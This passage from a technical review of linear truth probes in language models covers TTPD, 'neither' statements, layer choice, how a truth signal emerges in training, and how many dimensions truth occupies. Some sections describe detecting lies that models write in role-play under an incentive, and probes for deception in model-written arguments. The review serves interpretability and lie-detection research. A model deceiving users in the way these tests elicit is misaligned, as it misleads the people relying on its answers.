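2. Train a logistic regression to distinguish affirmative from negated statements, and keep its direction, which points from negated to affirmative.
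3. Project every activation onto these two directions, and multiply the projection onto t_G by the square root of the number of tokens in the statement.
4. Fit a logistic regression for truth to the resulting two numbers.

The direction from step 2 separates negated statements from affirmative ones, regardless of whether they are true, and is different from t_P. TTPD needs it because the best threshold along t_G differs slightly between affirmative and negated statements, and there is no dataset average to subtract from a new statement. The multiplication in step 3 compensates for projections onto t_G that shrink as statements get longer. This correction is rough and based on noisy measurements from one collection of facts, and Bürger and colleagues warn that it is probably quite inaccurate.

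They compared TTPD with logistic regression on the full activation and with contrast-consistent search, all trained on both polarities.

| Test on Llama-3-8B-Instruct | TTPD | Logistic regression | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out topics, affirmative and negated | 93.9% | 94.5% | 82.3% |
| Statements joined by "and" or "or" | 75.1% | 70.2% | 69.7% |
| Lies and honest replies in role-play | 95% | 79% | 73% |

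Once the training data covered several topics and both polarities, the full probe did as well on new topics as the low-rank one. TTPD did better when the form of the statements changed. It also classified 97% to 98% of number comparisons correctly, against 87% to 90% for logistic regression, whose results varied much more between training samples.

The role-play test is the most demanding, because the model wrote the statements itself. In one scenario, an estate agent who needs a sale is asked about a house with hidden termites. Each of the 26 scenarios had a version with an incentive to lie and a version without, and the model wrote four replies to each version. Bürger sorted the 208 replies by hand. The headline figure covers only the 49 clear lies and 55 clearly honest replies, half of the total. Bürger and colleagues later gave 93.8% for this test in their conference slides. TTPD caught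 90% of the clear lies and logistic regression 57%, with a standard deviation of 26 percentage points across training samples. A probe could do well on this test by detecting the incentive to lie. TTPD also correctly classified 90% of the honest replies given when there was an incentive, but there were only six of these, so this is weak evidence that it wasn't just detecting the incentive.

It is unclear how much of TTPD's advantage over logistic regression comes from low rank, because TTPD also estimates the truth direction differently, uses a threshold that depends on polarity, and corrects for length. The comparison uses accuracy, so some of logistic regression's errors may come from a badly placed threshold. The choice of training data has had a more obvious influence on later work. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) covers eight existing detectors, including a linear probe trained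 on affirmative and negated facts, and identifies training data as the biggest difference between them.

### Statements that are neither true nor false

The model with τ = ±1 cannot represent a statement whose truth value the language model cannot determine. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, add a third category. They call a statement true if the language model's knowledge supports it enough, false if that knowledge supports its negation enough, and neither if it does not support either one enough. Because nobody can inspect that knowledge directly, they created "neither" statements with invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They combined these with true and false statements about cities, medicines and word meanings, in both affirmative and negated forms, and tested 16 language models with about 3 to 14 billion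 parameters.

One study gave TTPD and two other binary probes a way to abstain, using conformal prediction, which calibrates a probe's scores on labelled examples and returns a set of plausible labels. A statement counted as neither true nor false if its set contained both labels or none. The probes still often labelled statements about invented cities and medicines true or false with confidence. This is a serious limitation for practical use, but it is unsurprising, because training pushes true and false statements to opposite sides without pushing unfamiliar ones towards the middle.

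Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that TTPD also transferred less well between datasets than in the original tests. One likely reason is that they trained each probe on one dataset and tested it on the others, whereas Bürger and colleagues trained on all topics but one.

Probes with three classes did much better, as expected, since their training data included labelled "neither" statements. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad propose one called sAwMIL, which reads every token in the statement and combines three linear probes, for "is true", "is false" and "is neither". Each separates its own class from the other two. The "is true" and "is false" directions were clearly less opposed than the cosine similarity of −1 that might be expected if truth and falsehood were opposite ends of one axis. The pair had an effective rank of 1.93, where 1 means that both lie on a single line and 2 means that they are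 perpendicular and equally long. The effective rank was 1.73 for a three-class support vector machine that read only the last token.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude that models encode truth and falsehood as related concepts instead of polar opposites. The geometry allows a more modest reading. Suppose that true statements average (1, 1), false ones (−1, 1) and "neither" statements (0, −1), where the first coordinate is truth and the second is how familiar the names are. Truth and falsehood are exact opposites along the first coordinate. But a probe for "is true" must also exclude unfamiliar names, so with equal numbers in each class its mean difference is

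(1, 1) − (−0.5, 0) = (1.5, 1).

The direction for "is false" is (−1.5, 1). Its cosine similarity with the direction for "is true" is −0.38, even though a single axis separates true from false perfectly. Three class averages that do not lie on a line always span a plane, so an effective rank near 2 shows that the third class needs its own dimension, not that the distinction between true and false needs two.

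That extra dimension could plausibly be familiarity, since every "neither" statement in these datasets contains made-up names. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that such statements may not represent other cases where a model lacks an answer. *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* compares statements about invented entities with claims from well-known fiction, which are also neither true nor false in the ordinary sense. The statements about invented entities shifted the boundary between true and false more than the familiar fiction did, and flipped the most judgements in fragile domains such as word definitions.

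## Why the signal is read in middle layers

Most of the results so far come from activations at a single layer, usually near the middle of the model. The choice of layer affects a probe's accuracy and can also affect whether it generalises. In at least one model, the balance between the general and polarity-sensitive truth directions changes completely over about ten layers, and this changes whether a probe trained on simple facts works on their negations.

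### Choosing a layer

The cheapest method doesn't require a probe. For each layer, a researcher compares the distance between true and false statements with the spread within each class:

R = (‖μ₁ − μ‖² + ‖μ₀ − μ‖²) / (V₁ + V₀).

Here μ is the average activation of all the statements, and V₁ and V₀ are the total variances of the true and false statements. The method selects the layer with the highest ratio. Bürger and colleagues used it, and *Probing the Geometry of Truth* applies it to eight Llama and Mistral models. The selected layer is 12 or 13 in the models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, and 33 of 80 in those with 70 billion. There is little evidence for the choice in Llama-2-7B, because the ratio had a clear peak only for the Spanish translations.

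If the classes are equally common and share a covariance Σ, the ratio R simplifies to ‖δ‖² / (4 tr Σ). Since tr Σ is the sum of the coordinates' variances, R does not depend on correlations between coordinates. In the two-dimensional example used earlier to compare estimators, R is 0.245 whether the correlation is 0.8 or 0, although the best linear probe has an AUROC of 0.95 when the correlation is 0.8 and 0.84 when it is 0. R also falls when activations vary more in directions unrelated to truth, even if a probe could give those directions zero weight.

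The layer where the ratio peaks also depends on the mix of statements. On affirmative statements alone, δ is proportional to t_G + t_P, so the ratio can peak at a layer where the polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, is strong. With equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, t_P cancels out of δ and adds to the spread within each class.

The second method is to train a probe at every layer and use cross-validation to pick the layer that scores best on held-out statements. Taking the best of many scores inflates the result. Vicidomini measured this effect by randomly swapping the labels within 45 true–false pairs and repeating the whole search over layers. The best layer then had an average AUROC of 0.588, even though the labels were random. Nested cross-validation avoids the problem by choosing the layer on one part of the data and scoring it on another. When Cho and colleagues checked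 two models this way, their scores changed by only 0.005 and 0.026.

Ties between layers also make the best layer hard to interpret. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), the best layer for Llama-3.1-8B is between 14 and 17 on three natural-language datasets, but 28 on a synthetic one. Several layers reached an AUROC of 1.000 on the synthetic dataset, so the choice of layer 28 was arbitrary and doesn't show that the signal peaks late.

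Marks and Tegmark used a third method, activation patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another to find the layers and tokens where the copying changes the output. This method locates activations that the model uses, but a linear probe may separate true from false statements better with activations from elsewhere in the model.

### How the two truth directions change with depth

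A probe's good score on held-out statements of the same kind is also weak evidence that it will transfer to other kinds. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a separate logistic regression probe at every layer for each of nine tasks. They tested four Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and gave the most detail on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers.

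| Task | What it requires | Example of a true statement |
|---|---|---|
| F0 | One fact | The city of Paris is in France. |
| F1 | One fact and a negation | The city of Paris is not in Australia. |
| F2 | Two facts joined by "and" | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany. |
| F3 | Counting over two cities | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Paris, Marseille. |
| F4 | Counting over five cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Spain: Oslo, Madrid, Lima, Seville, Cairo. |
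| F5 | Two counts over six cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Spain and 1 in Peru: Oslo, Madrid, Lima, Seville, Cairo, Rome. |
| A1 | One arithmetic operation | 37 + 15 = 52 |
| A2 | Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 |
| A3 | Three operations | (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13 |

On F0, probes were almost perfect from layer 4 onwards, so performance on F0 barely narrows the choice of layer. Poulis and colleagues also tested the F0 probes on the negated statements of F1. From layer 4 to layer 10, the AUROC was close to 0, which means the probes ranked nearly every false negation above the true ones. In the middle layers this reversal disappeared, and the probes transferred well.

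The model of truth and polarity from the previous section accounts for this change. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction t_P explained about 0.38 of the truth-related variance and the general direction t_G about 0.1. At layer 12, each explained about 0.33. By layer 16, t_P's share was falling and t_G explained more. If the two directions are roughly perpendicular, these shares are proportional to their squared lengths. A probe trained on affirmative statements reverses on negated ones when t_P is longer than t_G, so it should be reversed at layer 7, near chance at layer 12 and correct later, which broadly matches the transfer results.

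The activations at layer 4 must already reflect which cities go with which countries, but along the probe's direction they do not yet reflect how "not" changes the answer. To get an AUROC near 0 on F1, a probe must distinguish "Paris is not in France" from "Paris is not in Australia", even though it ranks them in the wrong order. A probe that only detected "not" would be at chance. Poulis and colleagues interpret the early signal as a surface feature such as sentence polarity, which can't be quite right because every F0 statement is affirmative and the probes had no differences in polarity to learn from.

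They also conclude that the two-dimensional subspace of Bürger and colleagues is a transitional stage in the model's processing, not a universal property of truth directions. Layer 12 does contain two truth directions of similar strength, as Bürger and colleagues reported for Llama-3-8B, a closely related model. Their advice to train on both polarities also still holds wherever t_P is more than negligible, and it does little harm elsewhere. But their result no longer implies that truth takes up a plane in general. A few layers later in the same model, one direction may be enough for simple facts and their negations, so any claim about the rank of truth has to specify the layer.

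Not all models finish this transition by the middle layers. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the near-total reversal on negated statements occurred at layer 14 of 28, which Vicidomini had chosen because it gave the best results on affirmative statements. Vicidomini would probably have chosen a different layer if the data used for that choice had included negated statements.

### Counting and arithmetic

Probes for F0 to F3 became almost perfect in early to middle layers, but those for the tasks that require computation (F4, F5 and arithmetic) improved in much later layers. At layer 12, the natural choice for simple facts, a probe trained and tested on single-operation sums had an AUROC of only about 0.65. The variance ratio also peaked at different layers for different tasks, so no single layer is best for all of them.

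F3 follows the pattern of simple recall, although it looks like a counting task. With only two cities, the model can check each against the country and combine the answers, as in F2. To test whether counting was the obstacle, Poulis and colleagues varied the number of cities. The AUROC fell from about 1.0 with two to about 0.8 with three, then barely changed with four or five. The number of facts to recall therefore seems to matter less than the need to keep count.

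The signal may appear late because the model can't represent an equation as correct before it has worked out the result. But Poulis and colleagues didn't check how well the models perform these tasks. A weak probe on A3 might mean only that an 8-billion-parameter model can't evaluate three operations in a single pass, in which case there would be little truth signal at any layer. The leading models of late 2026 are far better at arithmetic, so these results are a poor guide to where, or how clearly, those models represent whether an equation is correct.

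### Where the signal peaks in other studies

In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) covered the largest range of model sizes. They built pairs of true and false statements from Wikidata that differ only in the answer, and trained probes on seven Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The table compares the depths of their best layers with those in other studies.

| Study | Models | Material | Depth of best layer |
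|---|---|---|---|
| *Probing the Geometry of Truth* | Llama and Mistral, 7–70 billion | Simple statements | 33–41% |
| Vicidomini | 14 models under 4 billion | CounterFact | 36–63% |
| Cho and colleagues | 8 models, 1–14 billion | TruthfulQA | 46–75% |
| Cho and colleagues | GPT-2, 124–774 million | TruthfulQA | 100% |
| Wu and Wei | Qwen2.5, 0.5–72 billion | Wikidata statements | 64–80% |

Most of these results fall in the middle layers, but they span a wide range. Part of the variation comes from the dataset and the method. For Gemma-2-2B, Cho and colleagues found the peak at 62% of the model's depth, using logistic regression on TruthfulQA. Vicidomini found it at 46%, using the dominant direction of true–false differences on CounterFact, a collection of short factual claims. A layer chosen in one study may therefore be a poor choice for another dataset, even with the same model.

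The three GPT-2 models are the clear exception, with peaks at their last layer. Size alone does not seem to explain this, because Qwen2.5-0.5B is smaller than the largest of the three and peaks at about 54% of its depth in Vicidomini's tests. Wu and Wei also never found the last layer to be the best, even in the 0.5-billion-parameter model. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and had much less training than the newer models, which may matter more than its size. A weakly trained model may need all its layers to produce what a better-trained one computes halfway through, though nobody has tested this directly.

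Some studies find no clear decline in accuracy after the middle layers. In *DePass* (2025), the accuracy of logistic regression on Llama and Qwen models improves with depth and often passes 90% in the middle-to-late layers. Ravfogel and colleagues report more than 95% accuracy in all the middle and late layers of Llama-3-8B. Both studies used the full activation. Vicidomini's single direction, by contrast, loses accuracy soon after its peak, even when refitted at each layer. The studies used different datasets and models, but their results suggest that the choice of layer matters more for a low-rank probe than for a full one, which can combine whatever information about truth remains in later layers.

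A researcher can also avoid choosing a layer by reading every layer. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, Vicidomini found that combining layers changed the AUROC by between −0.015 and +0.019 compared with the best single layer. Wu and Wei tested a larger probe that reads every layer at every token. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it has 100,352 weights, compared with 3,584 for a probe on one layer's last token. It did better on the Qwen2.5 models, but only with many labels. Since it also reads more tokens, the comparison doesn't show how much the extra layers helped.

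### What attention and feed-forward steps contribute

Vicidomini compared the outputs of the attention and feed-forward steps at the final full stop, using 250 pairs from CounterFact. In all 14 models, attention output separated true from false statements better than feed-forward output did at the model's best layer. In Llama-3.2-3B, the AUROC was 0.887 for attention output, 0.814 for feed-forward output and 0.787 for the whole residual stream.

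Attention plays the leading role partly because of the architecture. A feed-forward step processes each token separately, so information about "Paris" or "France" can reach the full stop only through attention. Feed-forward steps at the earlier tokens may still contribute much to recalling the fact.

The feed-forward contribution is harder to measure fairly. Along a truth direction fitted to a layer's final output, the feed-forward step usually appeared to push true and false statements further apart. But that output already includes the feed-forward contribution, which biases the fitted direction in its favour. When Vicidomini fitted the direction just before the feed-forward step, in most models attention moved the two classes apart along it and the feed-forward step moved them closer together. The main exception was one of the two mixture-of-experts models, which send different tokens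 through different feed-forward networks.

Vicidomini tested whether this affects the later decline by switching off either attention or the feed-forward steps in the three layers after the peak, then refitting the direction. In Llama-3.2-3B, the AUROC at the end of these layers was 0.740 with both components running, 0.847 without the feed-forward steps and 0.593 without attention. Switching off the feed-forward steps raised the AUROC in all nine models tested.

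Feed-forward steps erode the truth signal, but this accounts for only a small part of its decline. In a more precise test, Vicidomini removed only the part of the feed-forward output that lay along the truth direction, one layer at a time. This raised the AUROC in 17 of 18 cases, by 0.014 on average, while removing a random direction made almost no difference. Removing the rest of the feed-forward output lowered the AUROC in three of the six models, by 0.021 to 0.033, so later layers seem to use some of what the feed-forward steps add. Vicidomini suggests that late layers shift from representing the fact to predicting the next token. That would explain why the signal fades and is consistent with the results, but the results don't establish it.

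### How training could create a truth signal

The signal comes from training. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, four kinds of probe at layer 12 of the trained Llama-3.1-8B all had an AUROC of 1.0 on statements about animals. When the model had random weights instead, they scored between 0.50 and 0.58. But language models learn to predict text, which contains many falsehoods, and nobody labels the statements as true or false for them. The toy transformer of Ravfogel and colleagues shows in detail how a truth signal might still emerge.

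Each training example has four tokens: a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute. An example might be "France's capital, Paris, Italy's capital, Rome", with each item as a single token. With probability ρ, both attributes are correct. Otherwise, both are drawn at random. A model that can tell whether the first attribute is correct therefore knows whether to trust its memory for the second. With a large number of possible attributes, this knowledge reduces the average prediction loss by

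−ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ) bits.

This is 1 bit when half the examples are true, but only 0.08 bits when 99% are.

The simplest version of the model has one layer, in which attention averages over the tokens so far. Training produces the following mechanism:

1. The subject "France's capital" adds a vector for its correct attribute, "Paris", and subtracts a vector for itself.
2. The attribute "Paris" does the opposite. It adds a vector for the subject it belongs to and subtracts one for itself.
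3. In a true example these contributions cancel, so the activation stays short. With "Rome" in place of "Paris", four vectors are left over: "Paris" and "Italy's capital" with a plus sign, and "Rome" and "France's capital" with a minus sign.
4. A normalisation step divides the activation by its length. This shrinks every other component more in false examples than in true ones.

Suppose each leftover vector has length 1, and the rest of the activation consists of two perpendicular vectors of length 1, one for the token and one for its position. The activation then has length √2 for a true example and √6 for a false one. After normalisation, the position component is 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 for the true example and 1/√6 ≈ 0.41 for the false one, so a threshold on that component separates true from false.

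A linear probe can separate these true and false statements only after normalisation. Before it, the activation is the sum of one part that depends on the subject and another that depends on the attribute, so the activations for France–Paris and Italy–Rome have the same sum as those for France–Rome and Italy–Paris. Any linear score therefore has the same total over the two true examples as over the two false ones, and can't put both true ones above a threshold and both false ones below it. Normalisation also makes the signal useful, because it leaves larger scores for the next attribute after a true statement, which makes the model's prediction more confident.

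Ravfogel and colleagues then trained every part of a one-layer model on 512 subjects, with ρ = 0.99. Within about 1,000 batches, the model had memorised the facts and predicted the correct second attribute with near certainty, even after a false first one. A linear truth signal appeared quite suddenly after about 7,500 batches. At roughly the same time, the model became less confident after false statements. The signal took longer to appear with ρ = 0.999, and it did not appear when the training data contained no false examples.

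### From the toy model to real ones

The explanation depends on false statements clustering in real text. Ravfogel and colleagues support this with a corpus of news articles in which annotators labelled events as certain to have happened or certain not to have. Two events from the same article were both "certain-false" about twice as often as expected by chance. But these labels are based on what the article reports, so a true report that a strike did not take place would contain a "certain-false" event. The statistic therefore shows that non-events cluster, but it is little evidence that false statements do. The assumption is still plausible, since some authors and websites are much less reliable than others.

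Tests on language models give it more support. Small transformers with 2 to 9 layers went through the same two phases when trained on CounterFact sentences paired so that both were true or both false. In Llama-3-8B, which was trained normally, the correct answer to a factual sentence was about 4.5 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding the mean difference between true and false statements at layer 11 tended to raise that probability again.

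Saved checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, an open model, show how the signal develops during ordinary training. Ravfogel and colleagues gave each checkpoint a series of factual statements and trained a probe to tell whether the context was true or false.

| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.467 |
| 10,000 | 55% | 0.667 |
| 40,000 | 73% | 0.759 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.831 |

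The two phases overlap here. The truth signal grows while the model is still memorising facts, possibly because new facts keep appearing throughout a real model's training. A bigger departure from the toy model is that the signal in Pythia built up gradually over many layers, and Ravfogel and colleagues found no evidence that normalisation creates it. The experiments therefore give more support to the proposed incentive for learning to track truth than to the particular mechanism.

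The toy setting also leaves out most of what makes truth difficult. It has only one kind of relation between subjects and attributes, it has no logical connections between facts, and its false attributes are chosen at random instead of being plausible mistakes. "True" means matching the attribute that is most frequent in training, so the setting can't distinguish truth from common belief.

The toy model contains no negation, which is its most important limitation for the results above. Its mechanism detects only whether a subject and an attribute belong together, so on its own it would produce something like the polarity-sensitive direction that dominates the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B. A general truth direction requires a further step that combines the match with the word "not", and the toy model does not explain how training produces that step.

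## Measuring how many dimensions truth occupies

Estimates of how many dimensions truth occupies range from one to nearly a hundred, even when researchers read each model at its best layer. Much of this spread arises because the procedures choose directions by different criteria and therefore count different things.

### Four ways to choose directions

A rank-k probe needs a matrix P with k columns. Four common procedures each produce an ordered list of directions, and the researcher keeps the first k.

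| Procedure | Each new direction maximises | Use of truth labels |
|---|---|---|
| Principal components | Variance of the activations | None |
| Partial least squares | Covariance with the labels | Full |
| Singular vectors of pair differences | Squared differences between paired sentences | Only to build the pairs and fix the sign |
| Repeated removal | Fit of a new classifier, after deletion of earlier directions | Full |

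Principal components are computed without labels, so they cannot overfit them. But activations may vary most along directions unrelated to truth. In Yoo and Skapars's deception tests, the few highest-variance components transferred poorly to the two harder test sets. The top 100 components still held plenty of relevant information, since probes restricted to them and trained on the test sets' own labels reached AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.95.

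Partial least squares uses the labels directly. For a true/false label, the direction with the highest covariance with the label is the mean difference δ, so at k = 1 the method is equivalent to using the mean difference. Cho and colleagues tried both methods on standardised activations in nine models, and in every model the two AUROCs matched to three decimal places. To find the next direction, partial least squares subtracts from each activation the part predicted by its score along δ, then finds the direction with the highest covariance again. The result is a combination of δ and Sδ, where S is the covariance matrix of the training activations. The third direction also includes S²δ, and so on. When all the directions are included, a least-squares fit gives the discriminant direction Σ⁻¹δ, as estimated from the training data.

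Raising k therefore moves the probe from δ towards Σ⁻¹δ, which can improve the AUROC even if truth occupies a single dimension. In the earlier example with formality, truth shifts activations along only the first coordinate, but the AUROC rises from 0.84 with one partial least squares direction to 0.95 with two. Using the best k to estimate the dimensionality of truth would give two instead of one.

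Singular vectors need pairs. Vicidomini uses minimal pairs such as "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet.", and subtracts the activation of one sentence from that of the other to get a difference dᵢ for each pair. The top singular vector v maximises

Σᵢ (dᵢᵀv)² = n × (mean² + variance),

where n is the number of pairs and the mean and variance are those of the values dᵢᵀv. Because of the square, swapping the true and false sentences of any pair leaves v unchanged, and labels serve only to decide which end of it is "true". The formula also shows a weakness. A direction can come first because truth shifts activations consistently along it, or because the pairs differ a lot along it in inconsistent ways. The polarity-sensitive direction dominated the mixed-polarity pairs in the second way.

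Repeated removal, the procedure from *Null It Out*, counts the rounds until accuracy falls to chance. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) applied it to models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters that had written arguments for correct and incorrect answers to exam questions. They counted 20 directions for deception in a 3-billion-parameter model and nearly 100 in two larger ones. Deleting δ once would have reduced linear probes to chance, so these counts largely reflect how much of δ each trained probe misses. In the formality example, a probe trained after the best probe's direction is deleted still gets an AUROC of 0.68, so this procedure also counts two directions.

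### Choosing k on held-out data

Whichever procedure supplies the directions, a sound way to choose how many to keep has these steps:

1. Divide the data by question or fact, so that every statement about one fact falls in the same fold.
2. Using the training folds only, standardise the activations, estimate P and train the classifier.
3. Repeat for a range of values of k and score each on the held-out questions.
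4. Choose the smallest k whose score is within one standard error of the best.
5. Score the chosen probe on further questions that played no part in choosing k or the layer.

The most common mistake is to estimate P from all the data and cross-validate only the classifier. With a thousand dimensions and a few hundred labels, partial least squares can find directions that separate even randomly labelled statements. If the test statements help to choose those directions, their labels leak into the held-out score. Scores near the peak often differ by less than the noise, which is a separate reason to prefer the smallest adequate k.

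The layer is worth choosing before k, the number of dimensions, because it can affect AUROC more. In one of Cho and colleagues' sweeps, AUROC with five dimensions ranged from 0.52 at the first layer to 0.92 at the best layer. At the best layer, going from one dimension to five raised AUROC only from 0.86 to 0.92.

### The sweep across 11 models

Cho and colleagues ran the most systematic sweep of probe dimension so far, on 11 models with between 124 million and 14 billion parameters. Each model read the correct and incorrect answers supplied with TruthfulQA's 817 questions instead of writing its own. For each model, they took the last token's activation at the best layer, used partial least squares to reduce it to between 1 and 32 dimensions, and trained a penalised logistic regression on the result. They kept all answers to a question in the same cross-validation fold and fitted the projection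 on the training folds only.

The table shows six of the models. The last column comes from a separate run that used linear discriminant analysis on the full activation.

| Model | k = 1 | k = 2 | Best k | k = 32 | Discriminant analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.718 | 0.750 | 0.758 (k = 3) | 0.621 | 0.549 |
| GPT-2-Large | 0.750 | 0.784 | 0.791 (k = 3) | 0.673 | 0.613 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.817 | 0.846 | 0.861 (k = 3) | 0.751 | 0.734 |
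| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.887 | 0.914 | 0.919 (k = 5) | 0.881 | 0.842 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.860 | 0.888 | 0.902 (k = 5) | 0.849 | 0.805 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.828 | 0.882 | 0.896 (k = 5) | 0.843 | 0.840 |

Every model's score peaked between two and eight dimensions and then declined, though the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, lost only 0.012 between its peak and k = 32. Most of the gain came from the second dimension, which added 0.024 to 0.054. All later dimensions together added at most 0.025.

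The number of dimensions at which scores peak is quite uncertain. The one-standard-error rule selects two to four dimensions in every model when applied to the published scores. However, when Cho and colleagues chose the number by nested cross-validation, they usually got five to eight, even for GPT-2-Large, which had peaked at three. In a simpler rerun on Qwen2-7B, the TruthfulQA peak moved from 5 dimensions to 12, although the scores at 8 and 12 differed by less than the variation between folds. The same rerun peaked at three dimensions for science questions, five for fact-checking claims and two for common-sense questions.

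### What the decline after the peak shows

Cho and colleagues argue that if correctness were spread across many directions, adding dimensions "would be neutral at worst". Since adding dimensions lowered the scores, the extra directions must carry variation unrelated to correctness.

That premise holds only if labels are unlimited. Each dataset had only 640 to 1,280 labelled answers, and with so few, adding a direction that holds a little information about truth can make the probe worse, because the added estimation error outweighs the information. The probe learns 32 directions from the labels as well as 32 weights, and each direction has 768 coordinates in GPT-2, so the probe has far more freedom to fit noise than its rank suggests.

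If the extra directions contain only noise, the truth signal is compact, and adding labels would not change the number of dimensions at which accuracy peaks. If accuracy instead declines because there are too few labels, a better-regularised probe should be able to use many dimensions without that decline, and several results suggest that it can.

- A penalised logistic regression on all 768 of GPT-2's dimensions scored 0.754 in one of Cho and colleagues' runs and 0.80 in another. The two figures disagree too much to show whether the full probe beats the best low-rank one, but both are far above the 0.621 at k = 32.
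- When they learned the subspace by another objective, for a causal test, GPT-2 fell only from 0.762 at 5 dimensions to 0.735 at 32.
- In all nine models with both results, the score at k = 32 lies between the peak and the score of discriminant analysis. Partial least squares should move in that direction as k grows, since discriminant analysis is where it ends up when nothing restrains it.

Discriminant analysis seems to do badly because the covariance is hard to estimate, although Cho and colleagues attribute the problem to differences between the covariances of the two classes. In the eight-dimensional subspace of Qwen2-7B, where there is much less to estimate, discriminant analysis reached 0.913, compared with 0.840 on the full activation. Its shortfall relative to δ was largest in GPT-2, at 0.170, where there were roughly as many examples as dimensions. Inverting a covariance matrix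 is least stable under that condition.

The decline is therefore better evidence about estimation than about truth. This sweep neither shows nor rules out that truth is spread over many dimensions. Repeating it with several times as many labels would show whether the peak depends on the number of labels. That number is unlikely to be the only influence, because the peaks did not follow the number of examples in the rerun on four datasets. The fact-checking set had 300 examples and peaked at five dimensions, while the common-sense set had 600 and peaked at two.

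### Why two class means are enough

Inside the reduced space, Cho and colleagues found that a very simple rule works as well as a trained classifier. It computes the average position of the correct answers and that of the incorrect ones, and assigns a new answer to whichever is nearer. With z = Pᵀh for the reduced activation, and m₁ and m₀ for the two averages, expanding the squares gives

‖z − m₀‖² − ‖z − m₁‖² = 2(m₁ − m₀)ᵀz + constant.

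The boundary is a hyperplane perpendicular to the line between the averages, so this is the mean-difference probe in k coordinates instead of d. In eight dimensions, it scored within 0.02 of logistic regression in all nine models tested. On Qwen2-7B with 400 labels, it scored slightly higher, at 0.907 against 0.894, presumably because two averages are easier to estimate than a separating hyperplane.

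They conclude that correct and incorrect answers form two clouds with nearly the same shape but different locations. Other results on Qwen2-7B support this only weakly, because scores varied between folds by about 0.04. Giving each class its own covariance raised the AUROC only from 0.910 to 0.921, while describing each class by two averages lowered it to 0.886, and by three to 0.897.

Correlated noise still matters. On the full standardised activations, the mean difference scored between 0.72 and 0.91, and moving to eight partial least squares coordinates added 0.034 to 0.081. Standard partial least squares makes its coordinates uncorrelated across the training data, so it already makes much of the correction that Σ⁻¹ would make. If the columns of P were perpendicular but not chosen to make the coordinates uncorrelated, with the first along δ, the two averages would differ only in the first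 coordinate, and comparing distances to them would rank answers exactly as δ does. Two averages are enough once labels have been used to build suitable coordinates. Without standardisation, the mean difference on GPT-2's full activations scored 0.469, no better than chance, because a few coordinates with very large values dominated it.

### One axis against a full probe

Vicidomini instead measures how much a full logistic regression gains over the top singular vector of the pair differences. The main results come from layer 16 of Qwen2.5-1.5B. Each pair stays within one fold, and the training folds determine the sign of the axis. The model can reproduce the well-known facts, such as capitals and chemical symbols, but it correctly completed only 32% of 200 sampled CounterFact prompts.

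| Material | Pairs | Single axis | Full probe | Gap | Share of separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known facts | 45 | 0.938 | 0.989 | 0.051 | 67% |
| CounterFact | 250 | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 | 77% |
| CounterFact and TruthfulQA mixed | 250 | 0.638 | 0.841 | 0.203 | 35% |

Vicidomini concludes from the gaps that truth is concentrated in one direction for facts the model has learned, and that the signal is weaker and more diffuse for facts it hasn't. Vicidomini also concludes that varied material needs more directions than uniform material.

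The evidence for the first conclusion is weak. The two gaps differ by 0.011, while the sampling error of a single AUROC is about 0.022 with 250 pairs and larger with 45. AUROC differences also shrink near 1, so gaps at different levels are hard to compare. The last column is meant to correct for this. It shows the distance between the class means along the single axis, in units of the noise, divided by the same distance for the full probe. Both distances are calculated from the AUROCs, assuming normal distributions. On that scale the order reverses, and the single axis captures a smaller share of the separation for well-known facts than for CounterFact.

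A comparison of 14 small models also fails to support the claim. In three model families, the published figures include a larger gap for a model that knew more, contrary to Vicidomini's report that the gap narrows within each family as knowledge increases. The Qwen model that knew least (28% of prompts) had a gap of 0.057, while one that knew 32% had a gap of 0.062. In the Granite family, the gap was 0.144 at 26% and 0.150 at 34%. The two Gemma models knew nearly the same amount, 36% and 34%, but had gaps of 0.098 and 0.007. A small gap can also mean that there is little for any probe to find. OLMo-2-1B has one of the smallest gaps, 0.028, but its full probe reaches only 0.644. A more direct test would compare equal numbers of facts that one model does and doesn't know.

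The effect of varied material seems more likely to be real. On the mixed set, the single axis captures only 35% of the full probe's separation. One possible reason is that truth shifts activations in different directions for different topics. The top singular vector then tends to follow the topic with the largest or most consistent differences, and it may be of little use for the others. In an earlier version of the experiment, which pooled eight kinds of relation, Vicidomini found that the overall axis had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the axis for one of them, the continent a place belongs to.

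The single axis had an AUROC of only 0.656 on TruthfulQA alone, so mixing does not explain most of its weakness on the mixed set. TruthfulQA's wide range of subjects may explain the low score, but its answers also differ from CounterFact statements in style and length. To isolate the effect of variety, a researcher would need to vary the number of topics and hold the format fixed.

### Why published ranks disagree

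Bürger and colleagues described truth with two directions. Other counts are higher, and they answer different questions.

| Study | What the number counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues | Partial least squares dimensions at the best held-out score | 2–8 |
| Yoo and Skapars | Principal components chosen for transfer, using test labels | 8–15 |
| Boxo and colleagues | Rounds of removal before probes fall to chance | 20 to nearly 100 |

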